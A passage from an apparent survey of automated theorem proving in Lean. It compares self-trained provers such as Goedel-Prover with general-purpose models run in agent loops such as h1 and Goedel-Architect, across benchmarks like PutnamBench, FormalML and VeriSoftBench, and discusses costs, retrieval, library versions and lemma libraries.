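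STP and the first Goedel-Prover were both developed from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and both beat it on miniF2F after training on their own proofs. On FormalML, STP scores 4 points higher than DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, while Goedel-Prover scores 14 points lower. This is the clearest sign so far that a self-training loop can improve a prover on its practice material and weaken it elsewhere, but doesn't have to. The comparison is not quite a before-and-after test, because Goedel-Prover started from an earlier stage of DeepSeek's model than the finished prover, and the sub-goals differ from competition problems in subject and length as well as in definitions.

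### Proofs about software

Verifying software takes a prover further from Mathlib, because every project defines its own programming language, machine or protocol. The 500 theorems in *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) come from such projects. On average, each theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its project, while PutnamBench problems depend on none.

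Each model had eight attempts at each theorem and a prompt containing exactly the definitions and lemmas that the human proof relies on. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the theorems, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2%, GPT-5.2 proved 12.6% and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 5.6%. The general-purpose models could also repair each failed attempt up to three times, which Goedel-Prover could not, so the difference in procedure explains part of the gap. Xin and colleagues list several possible reasons for Goedel-Prover's low score, including the project-specific definitions, the long chains of dependencies and the change of subject, but their test does not separate the effects of these factors. GPT-5.2's score shows that general training does not guarantee success on these theorems either.

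Even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on theorems with long chains of definitions. With the same selected context, its success rate fell from 38.0% when the longest chain had up to three links to 21.1% when it had seven or more.

A self-trained system can still succeed at this kind of work. On 100 of the theorems, Aristotle proved 69 and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 when both could also see the earlier lemmas in the same file. Aristotle worked inside the compiled project and could search for proofs there, so this test measures the harness along with the model. Goedel-Code-Prover, trained on program verification, also shows that a training loop can specialise in software if its practice problems are about software.

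These scores date from early 2026 and understate what AI systems can now do outside Mathlib. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

### One version of Lean

A prover can also become tied to one version of the library. Developers fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib for a training run, since otherwise a proof that passed in one round might fail in the next. *LAMP* (2026) warns that provers trained this way can be brittle when Mathlib renames or deprecates a lemma. *FormalRx* (2026) gives the example of a translated competition problem that writes the absolute value of a complex number as `Complex.abs z`. Newer versions of Mathlib have deprecated this in favour of `‖z‖`, so the statement no longer compiles. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, tactics also behave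 differently between versions.

*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of formalised mathematics that AI agents maintain, and reports how often Lean updates break existing projects. Without changes, 44 of 59 projects failed to compile with the next version of Lean at one update, 58 of 91 at the following update and 100 of 143 at the one after that. One broken line is enough to make a project fail, so the share of broken proofs was much smaller. Agents repaired the projects afterwards.

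Fixed versions also make testing harder. The software that connects BFS-Prover V2 to Lean did not support the version that Tao's half of TaoBench needs, so the prover could attempt only the Mathlib half, where its larger model scored 70.0%. Xin and colleagues tested Aristotle on only 100 theorems because they had to adapt projects by hand before it could run on them.

*Lean Refactor* (2026) describes a partial remedy, used in a system that shortens proofs. The system labels each piece of stored advice with the Lean versions in which it works and retrieves only the advice that works in the target version. This gave the largest reductions in four of six combinations of model and version. The test used PutnamBench instead of research projects because those depend so heavily on one Lean version that they stop compiling in another.

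### Better context and retrieval

The simplest way to help a prover with new definitions is to include more of the surrounding work in its prompt. Hu and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing them from the prompts for one file of a research project. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, proved 9.4% of the theorems when the prompt included the file's definitions, 22.4% when it also included the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34.1% when it included their proofs as well. TaoBench's prompts contain mainly what an exercise needs to compile, so adding the textbook's earlier theorems and their proofs might raise the scores considerably.

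A whole project rarely fits into a prompt, so a prover needs a way to select what is relevant. Yang and colleagues measured how much this could help on the FormalML sub-goals whose proofs need particular lemmas. With 32 attempts and no lemmas in the prompt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning proved 58.4% of them. It proved 71.9% when given exactly the right lemmas and 65.8% when these were included in a list of 20. STP improved from 57.7% to 61.9% with exactly the right lemmas but fell to 56.0% with the list. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B did not improve in either case. Retrieval apparently helps only provers that have learned to use the lemmas they are given.

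These tests always supply the right lemmas, but real retrieval is less reliable. On a group of theorems that depend heavily on other files, Hu and colleagues added lemmas chosen by a retrieval program. GPT-4o improved from 34.9% to 39.5%, but their own model fell from 44.2% to 16.3%. Nabi and colleagues tried a simpler program that searches Mathlib by theorem name. For five models on miniF2F, it either left the number of problems solved unchanged or reduced it by up to 6 out of 488.

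### Training on other projects

A more lasting remedy is to include other frameworks in the training data. Khaitan and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, on 3,256 pieces of Lean code from research projects outside the test. The training took about 8.5 GPU-hours. It raised the share of proofs completed from 11.2% to 20.4%, and the share of theorem statements that matched the project's own from 30.4% to 39.2%.

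The examples came from the projects themselves, so this was not self-training. The proof score is still below Goedel-Prover's 24.4%. All of the examples came from places where the Lean code departs from the original paper, and there was no control group of ordinary code from the same projects, so it is unclear whether that selection mattered. Nobody has reported results from giving a prover like Goedel-Prover the same extra training.

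Yang and colleagues used a self-training loop with 88,174 practice problems extracted from Mathlib and four other projects, none of which supplied FormalML's test problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B wrote eight proofs for each problem and trained on the correct ones. A single round clearly raised both models' scores on FormalML, especially with one attempt per problem. The practice problems were sub-goals like those in the test, so some of the gain may come from the familiar format. Self-training can tie a prover to competition problems, but it can also broaden the prover's skill if developers change the practice problems.

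### Learned lemma libraries

A system can also adapt to a new subject by building a small library of lemmas, without changing its model. *DreamProver* alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, a general-purpose model tries to prove practice theorems, splits the hard ones into sub-goals and keeps what it proves. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar results, proposes a more general lemma for each group, proves the new lemmas and discards those it rarely uses. After five cycles, the library has fewer than 100 lemmas, few enough to fit into every prompt.

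DreamProver's developers tested it on two subjects outside Mathlib. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, DreamProver proved 95 of 122 difficult sub-goals from FormalML, while the same model given 32 attempts and the relevant background in the prompt proved 59. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 85 and 25. On 19 olympiad problems in plane geometry, which use a separate set of axioms, DreamProver raised the number GPT-5.3-Codex proved from zero to seven.

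These comparisons do not isolate the library, because DreamProver also splits theorems and corrects its errors, which the models on their own did not do. Its library for machine learning came from other sub-goals of the same FormalML collection, and some of these may overlap with the test problems, since both come from the same long proofs. The developers measured the library's own effect only on inequalities, a subject that Mathlib covers well:

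| Version of DreamProver | Inequalities proved, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One cycle instead of five | 76 |
| No library | 55 |
| One cycle, and no grouping of similar results | 53 |

A large library of unrefined lemmas was thus no better than none. That fits a later analysis of LEGO-Prover, which found that it hardly ever reused its stored lemmas. DreamProver, by contrast, reused an average of 58% of its lemmas on new theorems across inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Building a DreamProver library from some chapters of Tao's textbook and testing it on the others, in both of TaoBench's forms, could show whether a library makes up for unfamiliar definitions.

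## Matched comparisons: self-trained provers and general-purpose models

Most of the tests so far gave general-purpose models only a few attempts at each theorem. A model that can call Lean, read the errors and keep working for hours does much better, so developers may no longer need to train provers on their own proofs or write programs that decide how to split a theorem. Testing this requires running different systems with the same model, or different models in the same system, and comparing what they spend, as several groups did in 2026.

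### Splitting theorems without training a prover

ByteDance's Delta Prover was an early sign that special training might be unnecessary. It uses an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Pro (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*). The model writes a proof and repairs it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it writes a proof sketch made of sub-goals, tries to prove each one, and revises the sketch if any remain unproved. Delta Prover solved 95.9% of miniF2F's test problems with at most 16,384 model calls per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 49.1% when it wrote 16,384 independent proofs per problem. On one olympiad problem, repair alone failed after 1,024 calls, but Delta Prover split the problem into 83 sub-goals and proved them all in about 332 calls.

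MechMath (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes its sub-goals from a failed proof. A program replaces the innermost faulty part with `sorry`, recompiles the file, and repeats until Lean reports no errors. It makes one replacement at a time because a single mistake can cause dozens of error messages in later steps that are correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The researchers compared three strategies on four of these problems, with a limit of 128 model calls for each. Writing new proofs solved none, repairing one proof solved three, and MechMath solved all four.

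*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) keeps its plan outside the model's context, as a list of statements ordered by dependence. One agent edits the plan and another writes Lean for one statement at a time. Other agents each check one yes-or-no question, such as whether a lemma is true. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system proved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a test set at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

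Hilbert (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to split theorems recursively into smaller pieces. It solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems but relied on a trained prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, to prove the pieces.

In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model plans the proof by writing a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem. It writes the blueprint in Lean and leaves out the proofs. Other copies of the model then work on the lemmas in parallel, and each sees only its own lemma and the results it may use. A copy that fails must either disprove its lemma or explain what went wrong. The model then revises the whole blueprint but keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

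One blueprint included the false lemma that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Mathlib lists the last digit first, so the zero belongs at the beginning. The prover disproved the lemma with the counterexample n = 5, and the next blueprint included a corrected version. The system disproved at least one lemma on 292 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model with open weights, it solved 508 of the problems in one attempt each, at a total cost of $294.

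### h1, a loop without a prescribed plan

Moalla and colleagues designed h1 to test whether all this structure is necessary. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model edits a Lean file that contains the statement. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and open goals.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.
3. When the model thinks the proof is complete, or has used up its turns, it submits the file, and SafeVerify checks the proof. On tasks that allow it, a proof of the statement's negation also counts.
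4. If SafeVerify rejects the file, a language model condenses the attempt into notes on proved lemmas, useful theorem names and failed approaches. The next round starts from the current file and these notes.

The loop ends when a proof passes or the budget runs out. The program doesn't force the model to plan or to split the theorem, but the prompt advises it to break complex proofs into lemmas and to use `sorry` to see the remaining goals. h1 therefore tests whether a program has to impose decomposition, not whether decomposition is useful.

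With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in a single run, at an average cost of $9.17 per problem. It solved the other two after eight more attempts at each, once the benchmark's maintainers had corrected some formal statements. This raised the average cost to $17.86. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems at about $38 each.

h1 also settled eight problems that the Formal Conjectures collection listed as open. One concerns W(k), the smallest number such that colouring the numbers from 1 to W(k) with two colours always gives k equally spaced numbers the same colour. h1 proved that W(k) divided by 2ᵏ grows without limit.

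Two other systems had solved all of PutnamBench by late August 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports an average of 18 lemmas and six hours per proof, and a cost of $1,469 for the most expensive one. The company has not released the model or the program. The other system, Humanfia, restarts a coding agent in a new session each round and passes on only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. The standings below combine these results with the best trained provers. Costs are for PutnamBench, and the total for Seed-Prover 1.5 comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which credits it with one problem more than its developers reported:

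| System | Model | PutnamBench (672) | Average cost per problem | FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | not public | 672 | $74 | – |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 | – |
| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 | – |
| h1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 90 |
| Goedel-Architect, July version | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 | – |
| h1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 | 43 |
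| Leanstral 1.5 | trained for Lean | 587 | – | 34 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained for Lean | 581 | – | 33 |

General-purpose models have quickly caught up with self-trained provers. The PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), lists GPT-5 with 28 solved problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 with 86. But GPT-5 was allowed only ten tool calls per problem, so part of the later improvement came from letting models work longer.

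### The same model in different systems

To compare systems at equal cost, Moalla and colleagues price the tokens that each run used. Counting tokens is not enough, because an output token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has cached. For a spending limit of B dollars per problem, they count the problems solved for B or less. The average cost is

(1/n) · Σ min(cᵢ, B),

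where n is the number of problems and cᵢ is the amount spent on problem i. Suppose a system solves one problem for $2 and another for $8, and gives up on a third after $20. With a limit of $5, it solves one problem at an average cost of $4. With a limit of $20, it solves two at an average of $10.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has been tested in the most ways. The first four rows come from Chung and colleagues and the last from Moalla and colleagues:

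| How DeepSeek V4 Flash worked | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs without tools, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% (200 problems) |
| With Lean and Mathlib search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% (200 problems) |
| Hilbert's method, 1 attempt | 83.6% | – |
| Goedel-Architect, 1 attempt | 99.2% | 75.6% |
| h1, 1 attempt | – | 89.0% |

The same model can thus solve about 6% or 89% of PutnamBench, depending on the system around it and how long it runs. Chung and colleagues concluded from their 54.5% score that tool use alone was not enough for hard problems. The h1 result suggests instead that their simple agent was a weak baseline.

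Goedel-Architect does better when given natural-language proofs. With proofs written by DeepSeek V4 Flash or the larger V4 Pro, and up to four attempts per problem, it solved 597 problems at $1.47 each. h1 solved 598 using only V4 Flash, at an estimated $1.08 each. To reach Goedel-Architect's single-attempt score, h1 cost $0.46 per problem and Goedel-Architect cost $0.44.

A difference of one problem is too small to be meaningful. The saving is also uncertain, because Moalla and colleagues ran the model on their own machines and had to estimate how much of the input a commercial provider would have cached. Still, the comparison is good evidence that h1 can match a prescribed blueprint at a similar cost. Goedel-Architect may finish sooner because it proves lemmas in parallel.

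A simple loop also needs good tools. AxProverBase, another simple agent, writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, the first error came from importing a library file that did not exist. h1 avoids this error because its file already imports all of Mathlib.

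When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's search, lookup and testing tools, its score fell from 69 to 49. Restoring any one of the search tools, or the tool for testing code, recovered most of the loss. A model that can look up a theorem's name does not need to memorise it, so these tools may replace some of what a trained prover learns about Mathlib.

### Where more structure still helped

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus comes in two versions. The basic one is a simple loop like h1. The full one develops many proof sketches in parallel, uses language models to rate them, and can call AlphaProof, the trained prover. Both use Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the same model on six Erdős problems that the developers had treated as open:

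| System | Success rate of single attempts, six problems |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic | 35.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full | 71.7% |
| h1 | 68.8% |

The full version's slight lead over h1 comes entirely from one problem, Erdős 125, which it solved in half of its attempts. All 16 of h1's attempts at that problem ended because Lean timed out. On the other five problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average of $121, and the full version succeeded in 76% at an average of $317, not counting the cost of running AlphaProof. This five-problem comparison favours h1 because it leaves out the one problem h1 never solved.

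These averages also cover only successful attempts, because AlphaProof Nexus's developers did not publish the cost of failures. Leaving out failures can hide a lot of spending. If a system succeeds half the time for $10 and otherwise fails after spending $100, its successful attempts average $10, but all its attempts average $55. With failures included, h1's average for the five problems rises from $121 to $138.

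The published results do not show how much of the full version's large lead over the basic one comes from the trained prover, because the full version also has the sketches, the ratings and the parallel search.

MerLean-Prover is the other exception. With Claude Opus 4.7, it proved ten FormalQualBench theorems at an average of $118 per success, while h1 proved nine at $44. One of MerLean-Prover's ten was a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups, which it proved in just over three hours after expanding its plan from 6 statements to 32. Using the same model, h1 failed to prove that theorem in eleven attempts, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total.

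GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the theorem in h1 without a prescribed plan. Moalla and colleagues expect newer models to keep closing such gaps, though MerLean-Prover would presumably improve with a newer model too. For someone limited to a particular model, a prescribed plan can still determine whether a hard theorem gets proved.

### Trained provers against general models

On FATE-X, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 problems in h1, nine more than Leanstral 1.5, which was trained to prove theorems with Lean's feedback. The general-purpose model might have solved more, because a configuration error had switched off the step in which h1 writes notes for the next round. On PutnamBench, that step raised the number of problems solved from 554 to 598.

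This comparison isn't matched, however. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token, and both figures are at least twice Leanstral's. It had a spending limit of $14.35 per problem, while Leanstral's 34 is a published score from a separate evaluation. The result shows that a general-purpose model in a good harness can beat a strong trained prover, but not how much Leanstral gained from its training.

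Moalla and colleagues also ran Leanstral 1.5, a trained prover, in the h1 harness on the 100-problem subset of PutnamBench. It was cheaper than two general-purpose models in the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, for solving any number of problems up to 72. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better for higher targets and reached 99, while Gemini 3 Flash was never the best choice. Leanstral's costs are estimates based on the price of another Mistral model. The comparison omits DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose tokens are cheaper still, so Leanstral may not be the cheapest option overall.

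### What specialised training still offers

The advantage of specialised training is clearest in small models that write whole proofs. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 67.6% with the same number of attempts and no tools. On PutnamBench, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, with only 32 billion parameters, solved about the same share as DeepSeek V4 Flash did without tools.

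Small provers are also still improving. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 at every number of attempts tested for both, when neither could correct its proofs. Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 PutnamBench problems with 2,048 attempts per problem, a record for an open prover of this kind but far below the 598 that h1 solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

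Low cost per attempt matters most when there are millions of theorems. At $1.08 each, one pass over the 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Prover's first training pool would cost about $1.8 million. The actual cost of a pass would be lower because most of those statements are easier than Putnam problems, but training takes many passes. A small prover can make most of the attempts, leaving the expensive model for the theorems it fails to prove.

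Another advantage of the small provers is their open weights. Researchers can retrain them on a new library, inspect them, or run them on their own hardware without sending unpublished work to a company. DeepSeek V4 Flash also has open weights, but its size makes it much harder to run and retrain.

Trained provers can also work as parts of larger systems, as in Hilbert and the full AlphaProof Nexus. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) pairs a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 with a specialist such as DeepSeek-Prover. Each model writes a proof, and Lean checks both. The general-purpose model can use a project's own definitions in a long prompt, but it makes more mistakes in Lean's syntax. The specialist has learned the syntax and common proof patterns but handles long contexts less well. TaoBench and VeriSoftBench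 found similar weaknesses in trained provers.

Chung and colleagues tested Hilbert's method with DeepSeek V4 Flash in place of both Gemini and Goedel-Prover. The system solved 83.6% of miniF2F, compared with Hilbert's published 99.2%. Losing Goedel-Prover, the specialist prover, may explain part of the drop, but the main model also changed, and the number of attempts probably did too.

### General-purpose models also learn from their own attempts

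Developers train general-purpose reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. The models in h1 have therefore also learned from their own successes, though perhaps mostly outside Lean, so h1 does not show that self-training is useless.

Companies mostly don't disclose how much of this practice involves Lean. Any company with a proof checker and a supply of formal statements could include them in its general training. DeepSeek also builds provers, so DeepSeek V4 Flash may have learned from those provers' proofs. If it did, its success in h1 would be partly due to self-training on Lean.

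Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that most frontier models are black boxes, and that they cannot measure how much the models benefited from exposure to the benchmarks. Where possible, they used models released before the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was released before the 2026 IMO and solved all six of its problems. The model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but its release date does not show how often it had practised writing Lean.

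General-purpose models have become better at Lean. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues had to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Lean 4, because models often produced code for the older, incompatible Lean 3. The improvement since then could come from training on Lean, better general reasoning and programming, or both. The matched comparisons can't separate these causes, because none tests the same model before and after training on Lean proofs.
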